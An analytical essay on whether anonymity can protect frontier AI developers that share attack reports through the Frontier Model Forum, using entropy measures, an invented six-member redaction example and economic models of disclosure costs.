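# Anonymity in threat-data sharing among a few frontier AI developers

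## How frontier AI developers share threat data

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Spies and criminals attack them to steal a model, tamper with it or get round its safeguards. Since March 2025 six of these companies have had a voluntary agreement to warn one another about such attacks through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that they fund and oversee. The agreement depends on companies admitting attacks to their closest competitors, which they may be reluctant to do. Leaving a company's name off the report may do very little to solve this problem in a group of six, because the other five may be able to work out whom the report is about.

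### From a single trace to a full account

Threat data is information about attacks and attackers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes several kinds in its *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2016). To see how they differ, suppose attackers send a convincing email to an engineer at one AI developer, obtain her password, and use it to reach the machines that store a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. The attackers then copy some of the files to a rented server.

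The smallest piece of threat data here is an indicator of compromise, a technical trace of the attack. Examples include the internet address of the rented server, the subject line of the email, and the hash of a malicious file (a short string, calculated from the file's contents, that identifies it). Another developer can search its network logs for the address, or hash the files on its own machines and look for a match, without knowing anything about the first company. But indicators go stale quickly, because the attackers can rent a new server within minutes and changing a single byte of the file gives it a different hash.

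A description of how the attackers behave, which security specialists call tactics, techniques and procedures, stays useful longer. For example, a group might write to engineers rather than executives, log in at weekends and move files out in small batches. The most detailed form is a full account of the intrusion, covering what the attackers were after, how they got in, which systems they crossed, which defences failed and how long it took anyone to notice. Its closest equivalent in NIST's list is the threat intelligence report, a prose document that puts the technical traces in context. The list also includes security alerts and recommended settings for security tools.

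Sharing this data is useful because, as NIST points out, companies in one industry often face attackers who use the same methods against the same kinds of system. A second developer that receives the server's address may find that one of its own machines contacted that server a month ago, and so discover an intrusion it had missed. If one company has the email and another has the server, an analyst who sees both can connect them and correct mistakes in either report. A company that shuts the attackers out also makes it harder for them to spread.

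AI developers seem to share threat data less than they could. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with people from industry, government and civil society, who ranked information sharing second in importance among the field's security priorities. According to the paper, an attack that one organisation discovers often stays unknown to the others until it recurs. The paper gives no cases or counts, so this is an expert judgement. Its explanation, which is easier to check against the structure of the industry, is that a handful of companies hold most of the security-critical knowledge, few established channels connect them, and the technology changes so fast that a warning can lose its value within months.

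The source is the organisation that submits a report, and a recipient is any organisation that receives it. The affected developer is the AI developer whose systems the attackers got into. The affected developer is usually also the source, but a cloud company that hosts its machines might notice the attackers first and submit the report instead.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dates on the Forum's *Publications* page. The same six companies were its members in June 2026, when its executive director testified to Congress (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

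According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, member companies fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up the board that oversees its executive director. The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations, but it does not lobby. It is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Most of the board members in that report hold posts in policy, global affairs or responsible AI, and none is a head of information security. A company that submits a report is therefore sending it to a body that its competitors help govern, regardless of which staff handle it.

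Few companies could meet all the requirements for joining the Frontier Model Forum. A member must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record on safety, and intend to contribute. For membership purposes, a frontier model is one that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum's *Membership* page, an earlier statement of the terms, included a request for at least three years of financial support.

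### The agreement of March 2025

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed its information-sharing agreement. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers to settle the scope and "establish necessary legal protections". Participation is voluntary and was limited to members at that stage. The Forum had also tried out briefings on material that was already public, alerting researchers at the other firms to work such as Anthropic's papers on jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat reports.

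Whatever a member shares must belong to one of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety, security or intended function. They include jailbreaks (ways of talking or tricking a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in what the model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. The Forum's examples are threat actors, routes of attack and cyber-threat indicators.
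- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carrying out advanced cyberattacks.

The intrusion in the invented case would count as a threat because the attackers were after a model's weights. The theft of payroll records from the same company probably would not, because the agreement concerns dangers unique to frontier AI. The Forum's examples, an indicator and a route of attack, each cover only part of an intrusion, so a company can share either without describing what the attackers did once they were inside.

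The agreement limits recipients to nine uses of what they learn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026). Five concern defence: detecting threats, monitoring systems for unauthorised access, finding and fixing flaws in the recipient's own systems, improving safeguards, and preparing incident response plans. Three concern the models themselves: safety-specific development, safety and security evaluations, and safety research. The last is writing internal policies and compliance procedures. A recipient may therefore add the rented server's address to its monitoring and revise its plans for stolen passwords, but it may not use the report in a sales pitch. These limits do not prevent a recipient from knowing or guessing which company was the victim.

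### What members have shared, and what is not public

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published by the Frontier Model Forum on 16 February 2026, gave the first substantial news of the exchange. It reported that members had shared material including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It described the exchange as secure and confidential, and said the Forum was planning a pilot with companies outside its membership. The brief in May called the first year's results "promising" and credited the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms, but did not describe them.

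The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice*, which explains how the organisation handles personal data, lists what members send: security vulnerabilities, safety classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests or answers) and threat intelligence. The material occasionally includes online identifiers, users' prompts and a model's outputs, or timestamps from suspected misuse. It may also include the contact details of designated staff at member firms. If those details accompany a submission, recipients can presumably see which company sent it, but they might equally be kept in a separate directory. The notice also refers to "de-identified" information, but this concerns the identities of individuals, not companies.

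Most of the visible activity concerns attacks on models through their ordinary interfaces. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes an information exchange through the Frontier Model Forum about attempts to copy models by harvesting their outputs. By late November 2026, the Forum had published a scheme for rating how dangerous a cyber jailbreak is. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* includes supporting statements from five of its six members. Admitting to a jailbreak is awkward, but every developer has them, so it differs from admitting to a break-in at the company itself.

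The Forum has not disclosed three things that matter for anonymity: whether it removes the source's name before passing a report on, how many submissions it has received, and whether any of them concerned an intrusion into a member's own systems. Its list of publications does not include the text of the agreement, and its standing page, *FMF Information Sharing*, links only to the announcement, the February update and the May brief. Felstead (2025) wrote in a footnote to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that there were "very few public details" about how the sharing works. The 2026 documents have since added the list of permitted uses, but hardly anything on the mechanics.

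This silence is weak evidence, because the unpublished agreement may well contain a rule on names. A security body also has a decent reason to withhold even the total number of intrusions, since with six members, a count of one would lead people to guess which member was affected.

Other channels exist or are planned. Meserole told Congress that many developers also talk voluntarily to the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he mentioned the information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) through which whole industries exchange threat data. The US government's AI Action Plan proposes an ISAC for AI, but *AI Integrity* (2026) criticises the plan for aiming the center at critical infrastructure companies that use AI and leaving out the companies that develop frontier models. Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic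 Threat Intel Sharing* that an alliance led by the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans for its own exchange in August 2026. For now, the Forum is the only channel built specifically for the leading developers to talk to each other.

### Sharing with competitors and reporting to the authorities

The Frontier Model Forum wrote its May brief largely to distinguish sharing information about attacks with competitors from reporting them to the government. The brief describes information sharing as a continuous, voluntary exchange that runs in many directions, in the hope of preventing the next attack. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria, and a law or an order usually requires it. The brief's third term, incident response, is the work of containing an attack and recovering from it. In slides of the same title for a NIST workshop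 two days later, the Forum stated that it plays no part in mandatory reporting.

After a single intrusion, the developer in the invented case might have to send an authority a formal notice, which would ordinarily carry its name, and might also choose to warn the other five members. A near miss, such as an email that the engineer deleted, may fall below the threshold for a formal notice but still be worth sharing.

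The distinction matters because nobody can compel voluntary sharing. The Forum argues that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability, and that companies would rationally share less if participation triggered a duty to report. The Forum has an interest in saying so, since its members would bear any such duty. The argument is still reasonable, because a company that loses nothing by staying silent will carefully consider the risks of sharing.

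### Four kinds of protection

If the developer in the invented case wants to tell the other members about the stolen password, four protections might make that easier. These protections are easy to confuse.

Anonymity means that recipients cannot tell which company the report is about. The other five companies learn about the password and the rented server, but not whose model weights were on the machines.

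Confidentiality limits who may receive the report. The five developers may know exactly whose weights it concerns, but customers and journalists never see it.

Under non-attribution, recipients may use the report but may not reveal who sent it or whom it concerns. An engineer at one of the five can block the server's address and warn her colleagues about the email, as long as she does not name the company the attackers broke into.

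Legal protection limits how others can use a company's shared information against it. For instance, a customer suing over a theft might be unable to use the company's report of it as evidence. The protection would apply even if the report named the company.

The Forum's public documents describe confidentiality, permitted uses and some legal groundwork. The legal groundwork is mainly meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree on or tell each other. The documents do not mention non-attribution or anonymity between members.

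Deleting a company's name from a report may not hide whose systems the attackers broke into, so anonymity may be harder to add than it seems, even though it looks like the simplest of the four. To be of much use to the other developers, the report has to explain which systems the attackers crossed and how, and perhaps when it happened and what they took. The recipients may recognize the company from these details because they are rivals who hire from the same pool of engineers and follow each other's work closely.

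## How a report identifies its victim, and what redaction can hide

Researchers who study anonymous messaging can measure how much protection a person gets from being one of a group, and the same measure works for companies. By that measure, a report to the Frontier Model Forum has little anonymity to begin with, and a few ordinary technical details can remove the rest.

*A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) defines anonymity in terms of an anonymity set, a group within which an observer "cannot sufficiently identify" the person. For threat data, the set consists of the organisations that a given reader cannot rule out as the affected developer. Each reader's set depends on what they already know, and it normally only shrinks, because readers remember what they learn. The word "sufficiently" leaves open how sure a reader has to be. A company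 might want near certainty before naming a rival to a journalist, but a strong suspicion could be enough for it to hint to a customer.

### How much anonymity six members can have

Counting the members of the set can mislead, because a reader may find some of them much likelier than others. Díaz, Seys and colleagues (2002), in *Towards measuring anonymity*, and Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, independently proposed a measure that takes this into account. They borrowed it from information theory, where it is called entropy:

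H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability that the reader gives to one member, and Σ means adding up the results for all members. The answer, H, is in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. On average, a reader would need at least H yes-or-no questions to find the right company. Andersson and Lundin, in *On the Fundamentals of Anonymity Metrics*, suggest converting H back into a number of companies by calculating 2^H. This effective set size is the number of equally likely companies that would leave the reader just as uncertain.

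A journalist who knows only that attackers broke into one of the Forum's six members has six equally likely candidates, or 2.58 bits of uncertainty. A member that receives the report can rule itself out, which leaves five candidates and 2.32 bits. That is the most anonymity the victim can have from another member, even before that member reads the report.

It will usually have less. Suppose a recipient has heard that one rival is replacing all its passwords in a hurry, and so gives that rival a 0.70 probability of being the victim and the others 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The five terms of the sum are 0.36, 0.33, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.22, so H is 1.46 bits. The rumour has reduced the effective set from five companies to about 2.7 without ruling any of them out.

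Díaz and colleagues prefer to divide H by its maximum, which gives 0.63 here, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as an adequate minimum. But two equally likely companies would get a perfect score of 1, so this measure is a poor guide to a group this small. The effective set size is more informative.

In an ISAC with 5,000 members, a report starts with 12.3 bits of uncertainty about its victim. A detail that rules out four in five members removes 2.32 bits and still leaves 1,000 candidates. In the Forum, a detail that rules out four of the five other members leaves only one candidate.

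A large group does not protect everyone in it. In one of Andersson and Lundin's examples, ten dishonest members of a 1,000-member system try to work out who requested a web page. They assign one person a probability of 0.46 and spread the rest evenly over everyone else. The effective anonymity set is about 83 people, but guessing the main suspect would be right almost half the time. Pfitzmann and Hansen make the same point about "likely suspects", whose position does not improve when more people join. In an ISAC made up mostly of banks, a frontier AI developer would be a likely suspect whenever a report mentioned model weights.

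Most of this research concerns systems that hide who is sending a message to whom. Díaz and colleagues explicitly exclude clues in the message itself, and Pfitzmann and Hansen assume for most of their paper that there are none. The arithmetic still applies, because it uses only the reader's probabilities, wherever they come from. Andersson and Lundin mention that another researcher had proposed 2^H for records in anonymised databases, which is closer to the present problem. The technology helps less, because a relay can conceal which company's computer sent a report but doesn't change the report's text, which may describe that company's chips.

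### An invented report

The report below is fiction, as are its six members, A to F. It continues the case of the engineer's stolen password. B is the affected developer, and it sends the others this account without its name:

> In early March, attackers emailed an engineer who works on our coding assistant and obtained her password. They used it to enter a data centre we rent. A flaw in the software that manages our Brand X chips then let them reach the storage for our model weights. Over two weekends they copied files in small batches to a rented server. On 14 March we shut them out and took the coding assistant offline for six hours while we replaced passwords. We attach the server's internet address, the subject line of the email and the hash of a malicious file.

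None of this is careless. Every sentence would help another developer. But the members know some basic facts about each other:

| Member | Data centres | Chips | Sells a coding assistant | Assistant offline on 14 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Owned | Own design | Yes | No |
| B | Rented | Brand X | Yes | Yes |
| C | Rented | Own design | Yes | No |
| D | Rented | Brand X | Yes | No |
| E | Owned | Brand X | Yes | No |
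| F | Rented | Brand X | No | Not applicable |

A starts with five candidates, B to F. The rented data centre rules out E, which leaves four candidates, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The chips rule out C, which leaves three, or 1.58 bits. F has no coding assistant, so only B and D remain, or 1 bit. The date, 14 March, doesn't identify the victim by itself, but A can look up which coding assistants went offline that day. Only B's did, so B is the victim.

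D identifies the victim sooner. It knows that it was not the victim, so once it has read about the data centre, the chips and the coding assistant, only B fits, even without the date. The member most like the victim can identify it most easily, and that member is probably also the victim's closest competitor.

Real readers would be less certain at each stage. A company that owns its data centres may quietly rent one more, and A's information about C's chips may be a year old. A detail would then make a member less likely to be the victim without ruling it out, and some doubt would remain at the end. But a real account of an intrusion would run to many pages and contain far more than four such details.

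### Denials, linked reports and outside knowledge

Even if B had sent only one sentence, such as "an engineer at a member company lost her password to attackers", the other members could still have identified it. Suppose C says on the next call that it was not the victim. D, E and F also have worried customers and were not the victim either, so they say the same. B can then lie to its partners, change the subject or keep quiet, and A can infer from either of the last two that B was the victim.

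Díaz and colleagues analyse the same situation in Crowds, a system whose users forward each other's web requests so that a website cannot tell who made them. If all the users but one pool what they know, the remaining user has no anonymity. Members who honestly deny being the victim in a report pool their knowledge in the same way. To prevent this, members would have to refuse to comment on every report, including those that don't involve them.

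Several reports together can also reveal what each one conceals. Suppose B sends two short reports, a few months apart. The first mentions a rented data centre and Brand X chips, which leaves A with B, D and F as candidates. The second mentions a rented data centre and a coding assistant, which leaves B, C and D. If A realises that both reports came from the same company, only B and D remain. If D makes the same connection, it can exclude itself and be certain that the company is B. Slagell and Yurcik, in *Sharing Computer Network Logs for Security and Privacy*, warn of a similar problem with logs, the records that computers keep of their activity. Several types of log together can defeat anonymisation when one type alone may not be enough.

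If A links the two reports because the same server address appears in both, it could mistake two victims of one group of attackers for a single victim. A permanent label such as "Member 4" would show whether the victim was the same. It would also let recipients follow a case over time and ask follow-up questions, but they could then combine every detail that Member 4 had ever revealed.

The hardest clues to control are those the reader already has. Suppose that B rents its data centre from E. E receives only the address of the attackers' server, searches its network logs for it, and finds that machines it rents to B contacted that server in March. Redaction could not have prevented this, because E identified B by using the address as intended. The example is plausible, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud computing. Contracts may restrict how closely a host can look at its customers'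 traffic, but a host that monitors its own network for attacks will see some of it.

Other recipients may have hired an engineer who was at B in March, or may use B's outside security firm. Even a fact about somebody else can be enough to identify the victim. Serjantov and Danezis describe five senders whose messages pass through a chain of relays. An observer can deduce whom the fifth sender wrote to by learning that any one of the other four wrote to a particular recipient. The fifth sender made no mistake and could not have known that the link was exposed.

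### Redacting the report in four steps

Pfitzmann and Hansen observe that, apart from giving false information, revealing less is the only general way to achieve anonymity, since every correct fact helps to identify someone. False details would hide B's identity, but they would also send the other five looking for the wrong flaw, so B has to remove details instead. The table shows what happens if B does this in four steps, starting with the details recipients need least.

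| Version of the report | Candidates for A | Candidates for D | What a recipient can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full account | 1 (0 bits) | 1 (0 bits) | Fix the flaw, search the right weeks of its logs, warn the right team, look for the same behaviour |
| 1. Without dates or the outage | 2 (1 bit) | 1 (0 bits) | The same, but it has to search many more months of logs |
| 2. Also without the coding assistant | 3 (1.58 bits) | 2 (1 bit) | Fix the flaw and warn engineers in general |
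| 3. Also without the data centre and chips | 5 (2.32 bits) | 5 (2.32 bits) | Watch for similar emails and for small transfers at weekends |
| 4. Indicators only | 5 or more | 5 or more | Block the server, search for the address, the email and the file |

The first two steps are a fairly minor inconvenience to recipients. With them, A is no longer certain who the victim is and has three candidates. D still has only two, and could identify the victim by asking F.

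The third step protects B the most, but it also removes the most useful information from the report. D, E and F use the same chips and therefore have the same flaw, but they no longer learn that it exists. They can watch for attackers who behave like this, but they don't know how to keep them out. B could reduce the loss by reporting the flaw separately some weeks later, as an ordinary vulnerability, without mentioning an intrusion. The others would be exposed until then, and a suspicious reader might still connect the two reports.

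By the fourth step, recipients have only indicators, which they can load directly into their security tools but which soon go out of date. A recipient that finds a match also can't tell whether it points to, say, a clumsy attempt at fraud or the theft of its model.

In *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence*, Mohaisen, Al-Ibrahim and colleagues (2017) conjecture that context is often as important as the indicators themselves, because analysts need it to attribute an attack and judge how serious it is. They do not measure this. The invented report makes the conjecture plausible, but the value of context must vary with the recipient's task, since deciding whether to rebuild a storage system takes almost all of the context and blocking an address takes hardly any.

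Context also helps recipients decide which indicators deserve attention. According to *Beyond Free Riding* (Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues, 2017), an indicator's quality depends on whether it is correct, how relevant it is to the recipient, how much it reveals about the attack and whether it adds anything to what is already known. Without an account of the intrusion, a recipient would find correctness and relevance hard to judge. The paper also says that many organisations are reluctant to share intelligence they have gathered first-hand, and mostly take in less significant material from other sources. If the Forum's members held back in the same way, they would not receive each other's most important reports.

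Slagell and Yurcik found the same trade-off in public collections of network logs. One collection protected the computers in it by reporting only broad ranges of addresses. This made it safe to publish, but it could support little more than conclusions such as which country did the most scanning. They proposed several standard levels of redaction, so that each organisation could choose one based on how much it trusts the recipient. B might send the full account to one member and the third version to the rest. This would work only as long as the trusted member didn't share the full account.

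Software can preserve some of what redaction destroys. *AnonLFI 2.0* (Kapelinski, Lautert et al., 2025) describes a tool for incident response teams that replaces each sensitive item with a code calculated from the item and a secret key. The same machine name always produces the same code, so an analyst can see that one machine appears in three places without learning its name. To compare codes across companies, the members would have to share the key, and any of them could then test a guess at a rival's machine name by calculating its code.

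The tool also misses sensitive items. In a PDF report of an attack, it missed 8 of 21, mostly because it misread dark blue text on a purple background in a screenshot. It missed 7 of 48 in the output of a vulnerability scanner. One overlooked machine name could identify B despite all its other redactions. A tool that looks for names, addresses and credentials also can't be expected to flag "Brand X chips", which is harmless in most reports but identifies the victim in this one. Somebody who knows all six companies would have to read the report before it went out, which might delay the warning too long.

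### When a report does not identify its victim

A report to such a small group does not always identify its victim. The cases where it does not are useful because members can sometimes bring them about.

Attackers may break into several members at once. If they use the flaw in Brand X chips against B, D and F, the technical details fit all three. Even though C knows what chips everyone uses, it still has three candidates for who wrote the report, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty. C can correctly guess that B was a victim, but B is one of three companies with the same problem and has not been singled out. An intermediary could produce this ambiguity deliberately by holding a report back until several members have contributed to it, or by using cryptography to match their indicators.

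A bare indicator often does not identify anyone, because it does not establish that an intrusion took place. The server's address might come from an email that an engineer deleted. It might also come from a security company that has never worked for a Forum member, and then the anonymity set extends well beyond the six. But a subject line that mentions an internal project points to the company that runs it, and attackers often set up web addresses that imitate their target's login page, which can reveal the target. B would have to check its indicators for such clues before sending them.

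The source may also be someone other than the affected developer. If E notices the attackers in the data centre it rents to B and submits the report, a reader who identifies E as the source has not yet identified the victim. How much this protects B depends on how many members rent from E. If B is the only one, a reader who knows that can infer that B is the victim.

Routine reports can hide a successful intrusion in the same way. Suppose each member shares 20 sets of indicators a year from failed attacks, and a successful intrusion adds one more that looks just like them. If a recipient sees B's name on one of B's sets, there is a 1 in 21 chance that the set came from the intrusion. A member that reports only serious incidents gets no such protection, because everyone can guess that its first report in two years means something has gone badly wrong. Routine reports can disguise a set of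 indicators, but not a full account of how somebody stole the weights.

So the claim holds for the kind of report that would be most useful, a company's detailed account of an attack on it alone. At least one reader will probably be able to work out which company it was.

### Whether anonymity makes companies more willing to share

All this matters only if companies care about being identified. There is some evidence that they do, mostly from interviews with people at much smaller companies.

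For *SMEs' Confidentiality Concerns for Security Information Sharing*, Shojaifar and Fricker (2020) interviewed seven people responsible for security at small and medium-sized IT firms in five EU countries. Each firm had access to a tool that asks about its security practices and gives advice. The researchers showed the interviewees a consent form with three choices: share nothing, let the tool process their answers to produce advice, or also let researchers use the answers anonymously. They then asked how the form affected the interviewees' willingness to share.

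All seven interviewees believed that anonymity would make sharing less risky. One said, "if my data is anonymised, I don't care how my data will be used." But they would not give answers that exposed details about their firms. One refused to fill in text boxes, and another accepted yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, whose answers can be combined into statistics, but not questions that called for anything more specific. This is discouraging for the Forum, because a full account of an intrusion requires a long and specific written answer.

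The study's seven interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, and Shojaifar and Fricker say they could not confirm that further interviews would have added nothing new. The interviewees discussed questionnaires rather than break-ins, and described what they would be willing to do, not what they had done. The study also made no comparison with firms that were offered no anonymity. Shojaifar and Fricker mention an earlier study of online communities in which anonymity made people share less knowledge, partly because some used it to attack each other's opinions. That seems less likely among six security teams.

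*Using trust and anonymity to expand the use of anonymizing systems* (Vance, Lowry and Wilson, 2017) describes an experiment with a simulated system for sharing security information. The results largely supported a model in which people adopt such a system if they trust its information, consider it low-risk and believe that it can make them anonymous. The last condition would be hard to meet in the Forum, because its members employ people who can go through the same process of elimination as A and D, and would do so before sending anything.

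Reittinger, Grill and Pernul (2026) provide the most relevant evidence in *Share and benefit*. They interviewed 15 security professionals and managers, mostly at European organisations ranging from tiny consultancies to large manufacturers, and then tested a prototype sharing platform in 14 hands-on sessions. Fourteen of the 15 interviewees named distrust of recipients as an obstacle to sharing. They wanted to share only within a closed group of members they could trust, but also to use pseudonyms inside it. One explained that companies worry about their reputation when others can "pinpoint" a record to them.

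Three of the interviewees already shared their own threat data in closed groups, usually by email or chat. They said that the lack of anonymity and the small amount they got in return often slowed the exchange, so they held back more sensitive information. Their situation is the closest in the study to the Forum's, though two of the three worked for the same organisation. Participants in the hands-on sessions reported that they were more willing to share, but the platform also offered payments, ratings and a marketing label, so it is impossible to tell how much the pseudonyms contributed. The researchers had hoped to observe a real community for several months, but privacy constraints prevented this.

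Reittinger and colleagues also recognised that pseudonyms can fail, because an organisation much larger or smaller than the others may be identifiable from its activity on the platform. They concluded that a community needs members who resemble each other and a minimum size, which they did not specify. Six companies that differ in their chips, products and data centres would struggle to meet either condition.

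## What a developer loses when it is identified

If the other members work out that B is the victim in the invented report, B's losses depend on who else finds out and what they do. Customers and investors can leave, rivals can use what they learn, and people harmed by the theft can sue. B has to weigh these losses against a fairly modest benefit, since its report mostly helps the companies that receive it.

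### Customers, investors and government buyers

Business customers may send an AI developer their source code, contracts and personal records. They can rarely inspect the developer's security, so news of a break-in may be most of what they know about it. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) gives the example of Egghead.com, whose customers turned against it after a hack in 2000, which contributed to its bankruptcy. Egghead is an extreme case. Its shoppers could switch to another website the same day, whereas a company that has built its software around one developer's model may need months to switch.

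Gal-Or and Ghose distinguish loyal customers, who buy from one company or not at all, from switchers, who will also buy from its competitor. A company can lose customers from both groups after news of a breach, but its competitor gains only the switchers. B would therefore lose more than its rivals gained.

Economists usually use an event study to measure how investors react to news. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the news, often from how the whole market moved, and attribute the rest of the movement to the news. If shares that normally follow the market fall by 3% on a day when the market falls by 1%, the estimated effect is a loss of 2%. Gal-Or and Ghose cite two early event studies, by Campbell and colleagues (2003) and Cavusoglu and colleagues (2004), as evidence that bad publicity about a breach reduces a company's market value.

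Such results are a poor guide to what B would lose. An event study needs a public announcement and a share price, and a report to five competitors is not a public announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic have been privately held for most of their existence, while Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have such large businesses outside AI that the theft of a model might barely affect their share prices. For a company that sells little except access to its models, the same theft could be far more damaging than the loss of a customer database, because whoever has the weights can run the model without paying.

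Governments are unusual customers because they can also question a supplier in public. Microsoft's president testified to Congress in June 2024 about how Chinese hackers had used the company's systems to attack federal networks, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024), reprinted from The New York Times. A developer that wants to sell to defence or intelligence agencies has to expect similar attention, and those agencies may care more about the theft of a model than the theft of customer data.

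### What rivals can use

Customers and investors can punish B only if the news leaves the Forum, but rivals already have the report. A could match the report to B only because it already knew that B rents its data centres and uses Brand X chips, so those details tell A almost nothing new about how B builds its systems. But A does learn that one stolen password was enough to enter the data centre, and that the attackers could copy files over two weekends before B shut them out.

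A could use this in ways that would be hard to prove. Without mentioning the report, its sales staff could advise a shared customer to ask every supplier how it monitors transfers at weekends, or a recruiter could call B's security engineers just after the intrusion, when they are tired and perhaps taking the blame for it. Such uses leave little trace, so it is hard to know how common they are, but the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists the fear of helping competitors among the reasons firms withhold information.

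A report can also reveal unreleased work. Suppose B writes that the attackers copied a complete model of two terabytes. If A assumes that each weight is two bytes, it can calculate that the model has about a trillion weights. If B sells no model of that size, A also learns that B is preparing one. B could easily leave out the model's size, which recipients hardly need, but a security engineer writing in a hurry might not realise it is sensitive.

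### Lawsuits and duties to investors

Customers could sue B for failing to protect their data, and shareholders could sue it for hiding a risk, but only if they know which company to sue. A detailed report could then become evidence against B, because it records when B learned of the intrusion and which defences failed. B's lawyers may therefore want a vaguer report even if they trust the other five members completely.

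US securities law requires companies with publicly traded shares to disclose certain intrusions, usually those that are material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider them important. The theft of the weights of a company's main model would probably be material, unlike an email that an engineer deleted. If B has to tell investors anyway, a report to the Forum identifies it only a little sooner. In the meantime, though, employees of five competitors may know something about B that its investors do not, and those employees would have to avoid trading its shares.

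A company about to sell shares to the public for the first time is in a more awkward position. Its prospectus has to describe the material risks to the business, and a warning that attackers might steal its models could mislead investors if attackers already have. Investors could sue when they found out. Bad publicity is also most expensive in the weeks before the sale, because it affects the price of all the new shares. The company therefore has equally strong reasons to be open with investors and to avoid any voluntary exchange that might leak before it has told them.

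### When a report is worth the risk

A simple rule combines these losses. Let b be the benefit that a company expects from reporting, p the chance that others identify it, and L what it loses if they do. The company should report if

b > p × L

If b is 5 and L is 100, in millions of dollars, the company should report only when p is below 0.05. But another member that guesses at random among the five others has a 0.20 probability of being right, which makes the expected loss 0.20 × 100 = 20, four times the benefit. By this calculation, B should stay silent even if its report contains no identifying details. If it sends the full account, p is close to 1, and b would have to be about 100 to justify reporting.

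The blind guess exaggerates the danger because a reader who guesses correctly by luck doesn't know it. Few customers would leave B over a one-in-five chance that it was the victim. Using a single figure for L also obscures how the groups differ, since rivals are the most likely to identify B but may do it less harm than customers would. It is more realistic to multiply the chance of identification by the loss for each group and add up the results. The numbers below are invented, and the possible losses again add up to 100.

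| Who identifies B | Loss | Full account: chance and expected loss | Redacted: chance and expected loss | Redacted, with stricter confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | 15 | 0.90 → 13.5 | 0.20 → 3 | 0.20 → 3 |
| Customers and investors | 60 | 0.05 → 3 | 0.05 → 3 | 0.01 → 0.6 |
| People who might sue | 25 | 0.05 → 1.25 | 0.05 → 1.25 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Total | 100 | 17.75 | 7.25 | 3.85 |

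With a benefit of 5, only the last version is worth sending. Neither redaction nor confidentiality is enough alone, and confidentiality alone would leave an expected loss of 14.35. Legal protection would instead reduce the 25 that B could lose in court. These figures may overstate the case for redaction, since b is kept at 5 even when the report is redacted. If the others send less in return, or can't help B trace the attackers, b will also fall.

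Staying silent is also risky, because the news may come out anyway. In the blind-guess case, reporting has an expected loss of 20. Suppose a journalist has a one-in-eight chance of discovering the intrusion if B says nothing, and the appearance of a cover-up would raise the loss from 100 to 150. Silence then has an expected loss of 18.75. The expected loss from reporting is only 1.25 higher, which is less than the benefit of 5, so B should report after all. The result depends heavily on how likely B thinks discovery is, and a company that has kept earlier intrusions quiet may think it very unlikely.

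### A model of two competitors

The rule does not explain where the benefit comes from. Gal-Or and Ghose offer an explanation in a mathematical model of two companies that sell similar products. Each company first decides how much to spend on security, t, and how much of its security information to share, s, which runs from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Then both set their prices. The first decisions change the demand for company 1's product by

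t₁ − k t₂ + d t₂ s₂ − g(s₁, s₂)

Company 1's security spending attracts customers, and company 2's draws some of them away, to an extent measured by k. The third term is what company 1 gains when company 2 shares information, because customers then have more confidence in company 1's security. The size of this gain depends on d. The last term, g, is the "leakage cost". The more company 1 shares, the more likely it is that news of its breaches will get out and frighten customers. This cost falls if company 2 shares more, since customers may then hear about company 2's breaches and switch to company 1.

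Company 1's own sharing, s₁, appears only in the leakage cost, so its direct effect on company 1 is harmful. Company 1 benefits indirectly, because sharing makes company 2's product more attractive and company 2 raises its price, which lets company 1 raise its own price without losing as many customers.

Gal-Or and Ghose suggest one possible formula for the leakage cost, α₁s₁² − α₂s₂² − α₃s₁s₂. With this formula, two identical companies would each share

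s = m d t / [2r(2α₁ − α₃) − m(2α₂ + α₃)]

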